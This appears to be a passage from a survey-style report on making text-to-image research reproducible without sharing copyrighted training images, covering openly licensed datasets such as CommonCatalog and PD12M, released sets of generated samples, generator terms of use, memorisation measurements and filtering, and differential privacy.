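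Researchers can study how a model behaves without seeing its training images. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examines methods that make a model forget a subject, such as dogs or castles, and measures the damage to related subjects. The researchers start from the public weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generate pictures from listed prompts with fixed random seeds, so other groups can repeat these steps without the training images.

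A similar dataset is also enough for comparing methods. A group can train the new method and an older one on the same open images, and if the new one performs better, at least some of the improvement comes from the method. This doesn't show how much of the original paper's score came from its data, but people who only want to use the method may not need to know. In any case, few university groups could afford to repeat a $600,000 training run, even if they had every file.

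However, the objection depends on outsiders knowing what a similar dataset would contain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Stanford CRFM's summary of its 2025 transparency index results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that developers that release weights score higher on average, but that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are in the bottom half despite releasing theirs.

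A substitute dataset also can't show whether the harbour photograph was in the original set, whether a test image leaked into that set, or which picture an output came from. A bias audit of the substitute measures bias only in the substitute. *No Safe Dose* could study how unsafe pictures affect a model by training new models, but not how many such pictures a company used.

Most of these checks are searches, comparisons and counts, which take far fewer resources than training a model. The best argument for access to the original images is therefore that people could inspect them, rather than that they would rerun the training.

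## Training only on images that may be redistributed

A research group that trains only on images it may redistribute doesn't have to withhold its training set. Gokaslan and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this approach fully for image generators, with CommonCanvas, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. One motive was reproducibility, since a group that may store and share the image files doesn't depend on other people's links. Another was copyright. Cooper (2024) explains in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that models can memorise protected works, and that training on public-domain or licensed material is a natural way to avoid this.

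Newer open projects produce much better pictures than CommonCanvas, but several of them include images that their publishers have no clear right to share.

### Building CommonCanvas

The researchers started from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr items with Creative Commons licences. Its image files were too small to train a good generator, so the researchers used its Flickr identifiers to download the photographs again at high resolution. They left out pictures with no-derivatives licences because the law is unsettled on whether training a model creates a derivative work.

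The resulting dataset, CommonCatalog, has two versions. The smaller one has 26,232,417 images whose licences allow commercial use. The larger one adds about 41 million images with non-commercial licences, for a total of 67,015,331. If the harbour photographer had posted her picture on Flickr in 2010 under a non-commercial licence, it could be only in the larger version.

Most of the images had no text, and the rest often had only a title or a web address. The researchers therefore used BLIP-2, a model that describes images, to write a short caption for every picture. This took about 1,120 hours on A100 graphics processors. Stability AI reports about 200,000 such hours for training Stable Diffusion 2, so captioning is a small part of the computing time needed for a model of this kind.

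The researchers call the method "telephoning", after the children's game in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. For example, BLIP-2 captions a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". An image model that trains on the picture and this caption doesn't learn the name. Prompted with the same caption, CommonCanvas drew a dog that fitted the description but didn't look like Snoopy.

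Two of the models use the network design of Stable Diffusion 2, with about 865 million weights, and each was trained on one version of the dataset. A third was trained on the larger version and uses the 2.6-billion-weight network of SDXL, a later Stability AI model.

### How many images a model needs

Even the larger version of CommonCatalog is much smaller than LAION's English list of about 2 billion images. To test whether size mattered, the researchers trained copies of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of LAION. The largest sample had 1.1 billion images, which was all they could still download, and the others had 90 million, 10 million and 1 million. Each model generated images from COCO captions, and the researchers used FID to compare these with COCO's photographs.

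FID relies on a recognition network that converts each picture into a list of numbers. Software calculates the average list, μ, for the real pictures (r) and the generated ones (g). It also calculates a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together:

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two sets have the same averages and covariances, FID is zero.

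The models trained on 10 million and 90 million images scored about as well as the one trained on 1.1 billion. Only the model trained on 1 million images scored worse. A similar measure, Kernel Inception Distance, gave the same result.

The extra billion images may still have taught the model something. FID averages over about 30,000 pictures, so a model could lose the ability to draw a sextant or a rare breed of sheep without a noticeable change in its score. COCO mostly shows everyday scenes, so its captions seldom mention such things. The researchers also suspect that Stable Diffusion 2's network is too small to benefit from more data, in which case a larger network might need more than 10 million images.

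A newer experiment with different tests supports the same conclusion. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of 11 datasets and reduced the number of different images each model saw from about 88 million to 4.4 million, without shortening the training. The score on DPG-Bench, which checks whether pictures match long, detailed prompts, fell only from 85.56 to 84.67 out of 100. With 1.1 million images it was 84.71, but the score on a test of drawing long passages of text fell from 0.384 to 0.349. Even the smallest sample drew equally on all 11 datasets, so the result may not hold for a small collection with little variety.

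The number of redistributable images therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. What the images show, and how well the captions describe them, may matter more.

### How CommonCanvas compared with Stable Diffusion 2

Gokaslan and colleagues also showed people a prompt with two pictures in random order, one from Stable Diffusion 2 and one from a CommonCanvas model, and asked which they preferred. People chose the small model trained on the commercial images 37% of the time. The figure was almost the same, 38%, for the small model trained on the larger version, which adds 41 million non-commercial images. People preferred Stable Diffusion 2 in about five of every eight comparisons, though the paper describes the CommonCanvas models as only "slightly less preferred".

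The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the large model and Stable Diffusion 2. However, the large model's network is about three times the size, so a LAION-trained model with the same network would have been a fairer baseline. The labels on the paper's chart also suggest that this comparison had only about 440 ratings. If so, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, and the study could have missed a small preference for either model.

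The paper is also inconsistent about which model it used as the baseline. In some places it names the public version of Stable Diffusion 2, and in others a version the researchers trained themselves on 90 million LAION images. A comparison with their own version would isolate the effect of the data better, because they controlled both training runs.

CommonCanvas did worse on faces, general photography and paintings. The captions may be partly responsible, because a model the researchers trained on 90 million LAION images with BLIP-2 captions also did worse on these subjects, although not on COCO. The prompts for these subjects came from web captions, which read differently from BLIP-2's. More varied captions might therefore help without new images. The researchers also suggest that users could train the model further on a specialised collection, such as images of faces.

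### Objections to the approach

BLIP-2 was trained on LAION-400M, so CommonCanvas depends indirectly on the kind of data it was supposed to replace. CommonCanvas's text encoder, which converts prompts into numbers, was also trained on LAION data. The researchers reply that they used only BLIP-2's captions and never had access to its training images. They add that US copyright often doesn't protect short phrases because they contain too little authorship.

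This is a good answer for anyone who wants to share the dataset, because CommonCatalog contains no LAION pictures. It is less convincing to an artist who objects to LAION altogether, because the project still benefits from a captioning model trained on LAION. Training a captioning model only on licensed pictures would be difficult, because the model would need good captions to learn from and Creative Commons images rarely have them.

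CommonCatalog's photographs were already about a decade old when the paper appeared. A model trained on them gets no examples of phones, cars or buildings from later years, so it can't replace a current generator for many everyday purposes. The researchers planned to add Creative Commons images from other sources. *Public Domain 12M* notes that Flickr has restricted access to its Creative Commons images, so collecting more from the site may be harder now. Others may also be unable to repeat the download behind CommonCatalog, which makes the published copy more valuable.

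Another objection is that photographers who chose a Creative Commons licence in 2008, for example, could hardly have expected image generators. A defender can reply that an open licence is meant to permit uses the owner hasn't thought of, provided people follow its conditions. That settles much of the copyright question about sharing the files, but it doesn't help a person in the photograph who never agreed to anything. *Public Domain 12M* uses the term "Creative Commons fallacy" for the assumption that copyright status also resolves questions of privacy and safety.

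It is also unclear whether a model's output can satisfy an attribution condition, or whether it must carry a share-alike licence. If CommonCanvas reproduced a memorised photograph, it could not credit the photographer.

Training only on openly licensed images doesn't stop a model from drawing famous characters. Given descriptions such as "ice princess" and "a teenage wizard with round glasses", CommonCanvas produced pictures that resembled Elsa from *Frozen* and Harry Potter. Gokaslan and colleagues judged that its pictures resembled the characters less than Stable Diffusion 2's did. CommonCanvas was also worse at drawing celebrities, which they regard as a possible advantage for privacy.

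Direct requests work better. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* reports that prompts as short as "Spider Man" produced recognisable pictures from a later CommonCanvas model. These examples used guidance settings of 10 to 20, which make a model follow the prompt very closely, whereas Gokaslan and colleagues had tested settings of 1 to 8. The examples show that the model can draw these characters, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

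The characters are also a problem for anyone who shares the dataset, because an open licence on a photograph of a costume doesn't cover the character. Such a licence makes republishing the photograph much less risky, but some risk remains.

### Public-domain images

Images in the public domain or under the CC0 waiver have no attribution or share-alike conditions. *Public Domain 12M* describes PD12M, a dataset of 12.4 million such images. Anyone can download it free through Hugging Face, and Amazon's AWS Open Data programme hosts the image files, according to *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*, Spawning's announcement of the dataset. The dataset as a whole has a permissive licence, CDLA-Permissive-2.0.

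The developers collected about 38 million images: 23.1 million from museums, libraries and similar institutions, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wildlife. They waited two weeks before downloading new items from the last two sites, to give volunteers time to catch wrongly labelled uploads. They then removed scanned documents, duplicates and unsafe pictures, and dropped the half with the lowest scores for visual appeal.

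They also compared the addresses with a registry of about 2 billion addresses that rights holders had opted out of AI training, and found no matches. In CC3M, a well-known link dataset, 25.4% of the addresses were in the registry. The lack of matches partly answers the objection about consent, though many people who would object have probably never heard of the registry.

A model wrote the captions, and the developers deleted the names of artists who were still alive after 1954. Otherwise a caption might attach a modern painter's name to an old painting in a similar style. The image model could then imitate that style when prompted with her name, and the painter would wrongly conclude that it had trained on her work.

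Users can report a picture in PD12M for any reason. If reviewers agree, they replace it with a similar one from about 25 million spare public-domain images. A group that downloads the dataset later may therefore get a slightly different set, but it can check what changed in each item's public record.

The main weakness of public-domain collections is that they contain too much old and Western material, so they suit a model of historical painting better than one of modern street scenes. PD12M has 12.4 million images, just above the size at which Stable Diffusion 2 still scored well in the LAION experiment, but the images in that experiment came from a much broader collection. The PD12M paper reports no model trained on the dataset, so it doesn't show how much the narrower coverage matters.

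### Training on ImageNet alone

In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained on only the 1.2 million images in ImageNet. They argue that web-scale training sets are either secret or losing images over time, while ImageNet is stable and nearly every vision laboratory already has it.

ImageNet has labels instead of captions. When the researchers turned these into captions such as "an image of golden retriever", the models learned little, scoring between 0.11 and 0.17 on GenEval. This test measures whether generated images show the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels provide only about a thousand words and omit background details, such as the grass behind a dog. ImageNet has no label for people, although many of its pictures include them. Two different model designs both reached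 0.55 when trained with long captions written by an AI model.

The small number of images also led to overfitting. After about 200,000 training steps, models that trained on latents began to fit the training pictures ever more closely but do worse on new prompts. The researchers countered this with CutMix, which pastes a small copy of one image onto another from a different category. They wrote a new caption for each combined image and trained on these images only at noise levels high enough to hide the edges of the paste. For one model design, CutMix raised the GenEval score from 0.51 to 0.61.

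The final model has about 1 billion weights and also learned from automatic predictions of how much people would like each picture. It scored 0.67 on GenEval, the same score the researchers report for FLUX.1 [dev], which has 12 billion weights and undisclosed training data. It scored much lower than FLUX.1 [dev] on counting objects (0.47 against 0.79). It also scored lower on DPG-Bench (81.2 against 84.0) and on an automatic measure of visual appeal (5.77 against 6.56).

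Such models depend closely on ImageNet. A smaller version had an FID (lower is better) of about 6 against ImageNet pictures but about 46 against COCO photographs. It could follow prompts about scenes outside ImageNet, but its pictures didn't look much like photographs of those scenes.

The standard setup takes about 500 hours on H100 processors, which many university groups could afford. Exact reproduction is therefore more realistic than for most image models. However, under ImageNet's access terms, researchers can't put the pictures on a public website. The model also relies on a captioner, a text encoder and an image compressor that were trained on other data, so "ImageNet alone" refers only to the pictures used to train the generator.

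### Fully open models of 2026

Researchers call a model fully open if its developers release the weights, the code and the data. Two projects from 2026 come much closer to the quality of current commercial models than CommonCanvas does, but neither uses only openly licensed images.

Aubin and colleagues host the image files of MONET, their dataset of 103.8 million pairs, and release the dataset under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. About 11 million of the images come from the part of CommonCatalog that requires only attribution, and 13.8 million are generated. But about 65 million, or 62%, come from LAION and COYO, which are both datasets of links collected from the web.

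The paper lists LAION and COYO under CC BY 4.0 and concludes that all of MONET's real sources have permissive licences. As with other link datasets, the licence covers the list of links, not the photographs. The paper notes that the licence for another source, Megalith-10M, applies only to the metadata. The harbour photograph could therefore be in MONET, under an Apache label, even if the photographer never licensed it to anyone.

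As a precaution, the developers removed 2.4 million images that came from sites such as Getty and Shutterstock, and 3.4 million that probably had watermarks. They openly state that this is not legal clearance and that users must check the terms themselves, but a user can't realistically do that for 65 million photographs.

They also promise to remove pictures from future versions on request, while keeping older versions online so that others can reproduce published results. People could therefore still download a photographer's picture from an old version after she asked for its removal.

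MONET does show that careful selection helps. The researchers trained two identical models, one on MONET and the other on the same number of images drawn at random from the original 2.9 billion. The MONET model did better on GenEval and on automatic measures of how well images matched their captions and how appealing they looked.

The other project is i1, a model with 3 billion weights from Princeton University. Zeng and colleagues trained it on about 163 million images from 11 "publicly available" datasets. Public availability doesn't establish a right to redistribute the images. YFCC100M supplied 98 million of the images. The rest include 13.7 million from a larger version of ImageNet and pictures made by Midjourney and OpenAI models.

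Link rot affected this project too. RedCaps, one of the datasets, consists of links to about 12 million images, and the researchers could get only 4.8 million. The loss matters most for the last stage of training, which used images at least 1,024 pixels on the shorter side. RedCaps was the only collection of real photographs in that stage, and none of the YFCC100M files was large enough. CommonCatalog has high-resolution copies from the same Flickr collection as YFCC100M, so it could probably supply many of the missing photographs.

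The datasets differ in size, rights and availability:

| Training images | Number | Rights in the images | Does the publisher host the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCatalog | 67.0 million, including 26.2 million for commercial use | Creative Commons licences that allow adaptations | Yes |
| PD12M | 12.4 million | Public domain or CC0 | Yes |
| ImageNet, standard version | 1.2 million | Mixed; access terms allow only non-commercial research and education | Yes, for people who accept the terms |
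| MONET | 103.8 million | Mixed; about 65 million come from general web crawls | Yes |
| i1's mixture | About 163 million | Mixed | Varies by dataset; RedCaps has only links |

### Scores against models with undisclosed data

The next table compares the newer models with three whose developers haven't disclosed their training data. It omits CommonCanvas because Gokaslan and colleagues used other tests. As a rough guide, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 0.50 on GenEval, so matching Stable Diffusion 2 is no longer a high standard.

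| Model | Weights | Training data | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-only model | 1 billion | ImageNet | 0.67 | 81.2 |
| MONET model | 4 billion | MONET | 0.74 | 85.56 |
| i1 | 3 billion | 11 public datasets | 0.84 | 86.73 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 12 billion | Undisclosed | 0.66–0.67 | 83.8–84.0 |
| Z-Image | 6 billion | Undisclosed | 0.84 | 88.14 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | Undisclosed | 0.87 | 88.32 |

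On these tests, i1 is close to the best of the models whose training data is undisclosed. It also scored 0.922 on a test of drawing long text, against 0.943 for Qwen-Image. But Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that i1's pictures "remain noticeably inferior in overall visual quality". Most of the other models they compared date from 2025, so i1 may be further behind the newest generators.

Small differences in the table mean little. Zeng and colleagues warn that GenEval may not match human judgement well, and scores can also depend on how the tester words the prompts. One of their experimental models scored 0.17 on GenEval's original short prompts and 0.73 after a language model expanded them.

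In a post on Hugging Face, MONET's developers argue that academic models fell behind commercial ones because the training data was secret, not the techniques. The results for i1 suggest that secret data was only part of the reason. i1 beat the best earlier fully open model by an average of 29.5 percentage points over five tests, although the earlier models had also trained on public data. The improvement came partly from a better network design and partly from better captions and a better mix of datasets.

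Researchers could test redistributable data directly by applying i1's methods to the commercial version of CommonCatalog together with PD12M. These contain about 39 million images before removing any overlap, far more than the 4.4 million that sufficed in the sampling experiment. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their datasets, YFCC100M was one of the two best collections of real images. This is encouraging because CommonCatalog comes from the same source.

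None of these projects has run that test. The model would probably need extra images to learn to draw text, since only one of the datasets in i1's experiments was enough on its own for a model to learn this well. Developers can make such images with ordinary graphics software, without using anyone's photographs.

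## Releasing generated samples instead of training images

A laboratory that can't share its training images could instead publish a large set of samples generated by its model, each with its prompt, its random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) and settings such as the number of denoising steps. Whether the laboratory is free to share these samples depends on whether anyone owns the generated images, what the generator's terms of use allow, and whether any of the samples copy a training image.

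Researchers often publish generated images, but no well-known paper seems to have done so expressly because copyright prevented it from sharing its training set. The closest case is GigaGAN and HDiT, two image generators whose developers released samples but no trained model. *Community Forensics* (2024), which collected images from thousands of generators, therefore used the released samples for these two. It doesn't explain why the models were unavailable. Other papers have cited privacy or safety when explaining how they share generated images.

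Ownership is an indirect factor in graphic design, where few real layered designs are openly available. *PrismLayers* (2025) releases an open set of generated designs with separate transparent layers, though its stated aim is to provide better-looking layers than earlier datasets.

### Three large collections of generated images

The best-known large sets of samples contain pictures that ordinary users made and researchers collected from public platforms, rather than samples released by developers who were withholding a training set.

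For *DiffusionDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) gathered 14 million images from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat service. Users typed a prompt and settings, and a program returned images and their seeds. The researchers saved the chats and matched each image with its prompt, seed and settings. They also scored the images for unsafe content, replaced usernames with codes, and set up a form for removal requests.

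In *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) did much the same on Midjourney's Discord server. To make the prompts easier for other models to use, they removed Midjourney's own settings, such as the model version. This makes it harder to tell which version made a picture.

*Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) uses images from Artbreeder, a website for making art with AI. About 95,000 people created them between July 2022 and May 2024. Many of the prompts name an artist, and 208,000 of them name the illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov. The researchers let artists opt out of having their styles imitated.

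| Collection | Images | Different prompts | Main generators | Seeds and settings | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | 14 million | 1.8 million | Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | CC0 |
| JourneyDB | 4.7 million, plus 45,803 from 22 other models | 1.7 million | Midjourney | Midjourney's settings removed from prompts | Custom terms |
| Stylebreeder | 6.8 million | 1.8 million | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (75%) and SDXL (13%) | Included | CC0 |

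People who use DiffusionDB can look for the source data in LAION's list, but Midjourney publishes no comparable list. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* describes its public datasets only as "a wide variety of data publicly accessible online". JourneyDB is therefore the best of the three for judging how well samples can replace a secret training set.

### What other researchers can do with samples

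Anyone can measure the quality of published samples, for instance by calculating their FID against COCO photographs. The prompts and settings used to generate the samples also help explain failures. Wang and colleagues found 13,411 pictures in DiffusionDB that matched their prompts unusually badly. One user asked for Superman and got a bowl of soup. The user had set the guidance scale to −1, which pushes a picture away from its prompt.

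Samples are also useful for comparing generators. *WILD* (2025) has 1,000 pictures from each of 20 generators. Ten of the generators received the same prompts, so differences between their pictures come from the generators and not from the subjects. Researchers use the set to test programs that identify which generator made an image. *Community Forensics* uses its collection to train detectors that tell generated pictures from real ones. Other groups train new image models on samples, and the results depend heavily on the task.

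Selected samples can give a misleading impression of a model. On Midjourney's server, users chose the picture they liked best and asked for a larger version. JourneyDB contains only large pictures, so it probably consists mostly of favourites. Sun and colleagues found that its pictures scored higher on a measure of human preference than pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the same prompts, but part of that lead may come from the users' selection.

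A laboratory could prevent this by announcing its prompts in advance and publishing the result for every seed in a fixed range, such as 1 to 10. If the weights are public, readers can also regenerate some of the samples and compare them with the published ones. If the laboratory withholds both the weights and the training images, readers have to trust that it published everything.

Even a complete and honest set of samples doesn't let other researchers rerun the training, audit the source data or do most of the other checks described earlier. If the harbour photographer finds nothing like her picture among a million samples, the model may still have trained on it, because models reproduce very few of their training images.

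Synthetic data can sometimes reveal which real dataset its generator was trained on. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) compared how models trained on generated faces responded to several candidate datasets. The test clearly identified the generated training set, and in 6 of 11 cases it also pointed to the real dataset used to train the face generator. This could help an investigator who already has a short list of possible sources. The test doesn't identify individual photographs, and it requires access to a model trained on the samples and copies of the candidate datasets.

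### Who owns a generated image

A laboratory that generates samples with its own model usually doesn't need to settle who owns the copyright in them, because either the laboratory owns any copyright or nobody does. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter in 2025. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not by itself give someone enough control over the picture to be its author, although people can own the copyright in creative elements they add themselves.

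Other countries may give generated images more protection. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion, because the user's choice of prompts and settings reflected personal judgement. UK law has long given copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it, though the government has consulted on abolishing this rule.

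If nobody owns the copyright in a picture, a copyright licence can't restrict its use. A non-commercial condition would then bind only people who had agreed to it by contract. A laboratory could still publish its samples, but it couldn't use the condition to keep other companies from using them.

Ownership matters more when researchers collect pictures that other people generated. DiffusionDB relies on the Discord server's rule that users dedicate everything they share there to the public domain under CC0. Stylebreeder relies on a similar rule in Artbreeder's terms. The terms of *JourneyBench* (2024), a test set that includes Midjourney pictures, describe US copyright in generated content as "an issue in flux" and rely on fair use if the pictures turn out to be protected.

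Copyright status may also differ from one generated image to another. For *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025), five artists and copyright experts rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, that each AI-generated work had its own copyright. Out of 1,786 works collected from social media, conferences and online galleries, the study kept the 542 with an average rating above 4. These ratings have no legal force, but they suggest that a single copyright label for a collection of millions of images may be wrong for some of them.

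CC0 also waives only the rights of the person who applies it. If a user's prompt produced a near-copy of the harbour photograph, the user could waive any rights they had in the generated picture, but not the photographer's rights. The problem is more obvious with models that edit existing pictures. Hill treated each output made from a COCO photograph as subject to that photograph's licence, and put outputs made from CelebA portraits in a restricted archive.

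### What generators' terms of use allow

A laboratory sets its own terms for images from a generator it built, but if it uses a company's generator, it has to follow the company's terms. Those terms may treat publishing an image differently from training another model on it.

Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), users own the pictures they create as far as the law allows, with some exceptions, such as that companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue need one of the more expensive subscriptions to own theirs. A researcher could therefore publish a few hundred of her own pictures. Producing a million would be impractical because the terms ban automated tools. They also forbid using the service to develop competing products and reposting other users' creations without permission.

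Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB by using a program to download other people's pictures, which Midjourney's current terms would not allow without permission. But these terms took effect in May 2026, about three years after the dataset appeared, so they are not evidence that Sun and colleagues broke any rule. A forum post, *Can I use the images generated by Midjourney in my project?*, quotes older terms under which users without a paid plan did not own their pictures and received only a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. If those terms applied to part of JourneyDB, its pictures may not all have the same conditions. People get the download link by filling in a form on JourneyDB's project page, which also puts the dataset under its own terms of use.

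OpenAI is stricter about training. Its *Europe Terms of Use* forbid consumers from extracting output automatically or using it to develop competing models. Its *Business terms* contain a similar ban on competing models, with an exception. Training an open image generator on these pictures could easily fall under the ban, but only measuring their quality probably would not.

Like other dataset contracts, such terms may not bind a stranger who downloads a published set. Midjourney's terms cover people who "receive or distribute" its pictures, but only after Midjourney has presented the terms to them. Developers have openly trained on such pictures. PromptHero, a website that collects prompts, released a version of Stable Diffusion trained on more than 60,000 Midjourney images, according to The Decoder's *Openjourney is Stable Diffusion trained with Midjourney images*.

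Some licences are written to cover models trained on the licensed model's output. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), about a Tamil language model, gives the example of a text-recognition model whose licence treats any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. The Agaram team holds that a model is not a copy or adaptation of the dataset it trained on, but calls this "a position, not a settled legal question". The team had also barred the use of closed commercial models to write the replies its own model would learn from, but a later audit found two places where text from such models had entered the training data.

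The simplest solution is to choose a generator with permissive terms. Aubin and colleagues generated part of MONET with FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.2-klein-4B and Z-Image because all three have Apache 2.0 licences, which the researchers read as permission to redistribute the output and train on it. The model card for *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a larger model with a more restrictive licence, still allows personal, scientific and commercial use of the output.

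But the developer of a generator can license only the rights it holds. Z-Image's training data is undisclosed, so Aubin and colleagues could not search it for photographs that their generated pictures might have copied.

### How often image models copy

Before text-to-image models became popular, *Multimeasurement Generative Models* (2021) warned that some generated samples might be very similar or identical to training images. It advised people to follow the training data's licence terms when using samples.

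Somepalli and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and New York University, measured this for Stable Diffusion in 2022. According to TRAILS's *Image-generating AI Can Copy and Paste from Training Data, Raising IP Concerns*, they generated pictures from 9,000 captions taken from a selection of LAION images. They then searched for the training image most similar to each picture. They measured similarity with SSCD, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers suited to recognising copies. The score is the cosine between two such lists, as in LAION's caption filter, so it can be at most 1.

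About 1.88% of the generated pictures scored above 0.5. A match at that level may be a copied background or object rather than a whole picture. For example, the prompt "Canvas Wall Art Print" repeatedly produced the same sofa.

The researchers considered their figure an underestimate. They searched only 12 million images, or 0.6% of the roughly 2 billion in the training set, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The similarity score can also miss copies. But they prompted the model with captions from its training data, which probably makes copying more likely than ordinary users' prompts would.

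*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, looked for much closer copies. The researchers selected the 350,000 most frequently duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. If a model generates a new scene each time, the 500 pictures should differ, so the researchers looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture and compared those pictures with the training images.

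Researchers found 103 near-identical copies of training images, according to The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates from training material*. The number is better read as a count of different training images, each of which the model reproduced repeatedly, so the attack succeeded for about 0.03% of the captions. The article treats it as 103 of the 175 million generated pictures, which must understate the share of copies among them.

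The same team tested Google's Imagen on the 1,000 most duplicated captions and extracted 23 training images, a rate of 2.3%. The researchers concluded that Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion. Some of the difference may come from the choice of captions, since the Imagen test used a much narrower selection of duplicated images, which are easier to extract.

Removing duplicates from the training set reduces copying but doesn't end it. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) extracted images from several models, including Midjourney. It describes "template verbatims", in which the model copies most of a picture but the content of certain fixed areas varies. These can occur even after a developer has removed duplicates. For example, a shop's pictures of one product in 20 patterns are not exact duplicates, but the model still trains on the same layout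 20 times.

Newer studies don't report how often current models copy their training images. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 and RealisticVision, and counted a prompt as memorised if at least one of 20 generated images scored above 0.7 on SSCD. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) still used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both started from prompts that earlier researchers had linked to copying. The first used 446 image-prompt pairs for version 1.4, and the second used 500 prompts. Using these prompts is a sensible way to test remedies, but it can't show how often ordinary prompts lead to copying. There seems to be no published rate for FLUX, Qwen-Image or other recent generators. Their developers may have reduced copying, but outsiders can't measure a comparable rate without the training images.

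### Near-copies in a release of 100,000 samples

If a share p of a model's outputs are near-copies, a release of N samples will contain about pN of them. Suppose the harbour laboratory publishes 100,000 samples, and its model copies at the rate Somepalli and colleagues measured, with near-copies defined as pictures that score above 0.5 on SSCD:

pN = 0.0188 × 100,000 = 1,880

Even a small release can contain near-copies. If each sample is drawn independently and has a 1.88% chance of being a near-copy, a set of 100 has about an 85% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9812^100).

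The true number could be very different for another model. Fewer pictures would count under a stricter definition, such as a score above 0.7. The laboratory's own prompts might also trigger less copying than training captions do. But even if only one sample in 10,000 were a near-copy, the release would contain about ten near-copies, each of which might infringe someone's copyright.

### Filtering out near-copies

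The laboratory can look for these pictures before it publishes, because it still has the training images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the SSCD numbers for every training image and every sample.
2. Find the training image most similar to each sample.
3. Remove samples that score above a chosen threshold, and check some of those just below it by eye.
4. Publish the remaining samples with their scores and the threshold.

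A sample that shows the harbour photograph with slightly different clouds should score high, and the filter should remove it. If the filter catches 90% of the 1,880 near-copies, 188 will remain. A lower threshold would catch more, but it would also remove harmless pictures of common subjects, such as a plain white mug, that closely resemble a training image by coincidence. The released samples would then be less representative of what the model produces.

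*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), for example, provides 97.7 GiB of generated images from 16 versions of its set-up, with a table giving each image's similarity to the nearest real one. According to the paper, this score is "not a proof of non-reproduction". The release has a non-commercial, share-alike licence because its two data sources require those terms, which still applied even though the images were generated.

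The laboratory could also prevent some copies during generation. *ProCreate, Don't Reproduce! Propulsive Energy Diffusion for Creative Generation* (2024) presents a method for doing this with Stable Diffusion. For each sample, the method selects the 10,000 training images with the most similar captions from 12 million, then steers the generated image away from them.

Neither method deals with every copyright problem. A filter that compares whole pictures may miss a copied detail in one corner. It may also keep a drawing of Spider-Man in a pose that no training image shows, even though copyright protects the character.

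The main weakness of filtering is that outsiders can't check it. To repeat the second step, they would need the images that the laboratory is withholding. They learn little from a published score of 0.31 for a sample if they can't see the picture it refers to or confirm that the laboratory searched the whole training set. A reverse image search may find a widely copied photograph, but a failed search doesn't rule out a copy of a picture that has gone offline or was never public. If the laboratory made an honest mistake, such as leaving one folder out of the comparison, nobody else would notice.

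Some researchers have tried to limit copying through the training method itself, so that safety depends less on a filter. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training image can affect the result. Let D be a training set, D′ the same set without one picture, and M the training method, which involves random choices. For every possible set of results S:

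Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are small, training without the harbour photograph is almost as likely to produce the same model, and the limit also applies to any samples the model generates. The protection weakens if the training set contains many copies of the photograph, since the formula only covers the removal of one. The models in the study had more than 80 million weights and were trained on CIFAR-10 and a set of medical tissue images, so the results don't show that the method would work for a modern text-to-image model.

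*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) takes a similar approach but applies the limit specifically to copyrighted works. It compares the model with a "safe" one that never had access to the work. In one version of the definition, the model may be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe one to produce any given picture. If k is small and the safe model would almost never draw the harbour photograph by chance, the released model will almost never draw it either.

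Outsiders could check the mathematics and code behind both methods without seeing any training images. They would still have to trust that the laboratory ran that code on the data it described and removed duplicates first.

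## How well generated images replace real ones in training

A group checking the harbour laboratory's paper could train on the published generated images instead of the withheld real ones. In most experiments, though, a model trained only on generated images does clearly worse than one trained on the same number of real images. Generated images work better as an addition to real ones.

### Why samples contain less than the originals

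A generator can pass on only what it has learned. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, express this with a rule from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let D be the original images, S a set of samples from a model trained only on D, and T whatever someone wants to learn, such as what a certain aircraft looks like. Then

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; D)

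where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Generating more samples can't recover anything the model failed to learn. Many generators also use a text encoder or compressor trained on other data, which may add some information from elsewhere.

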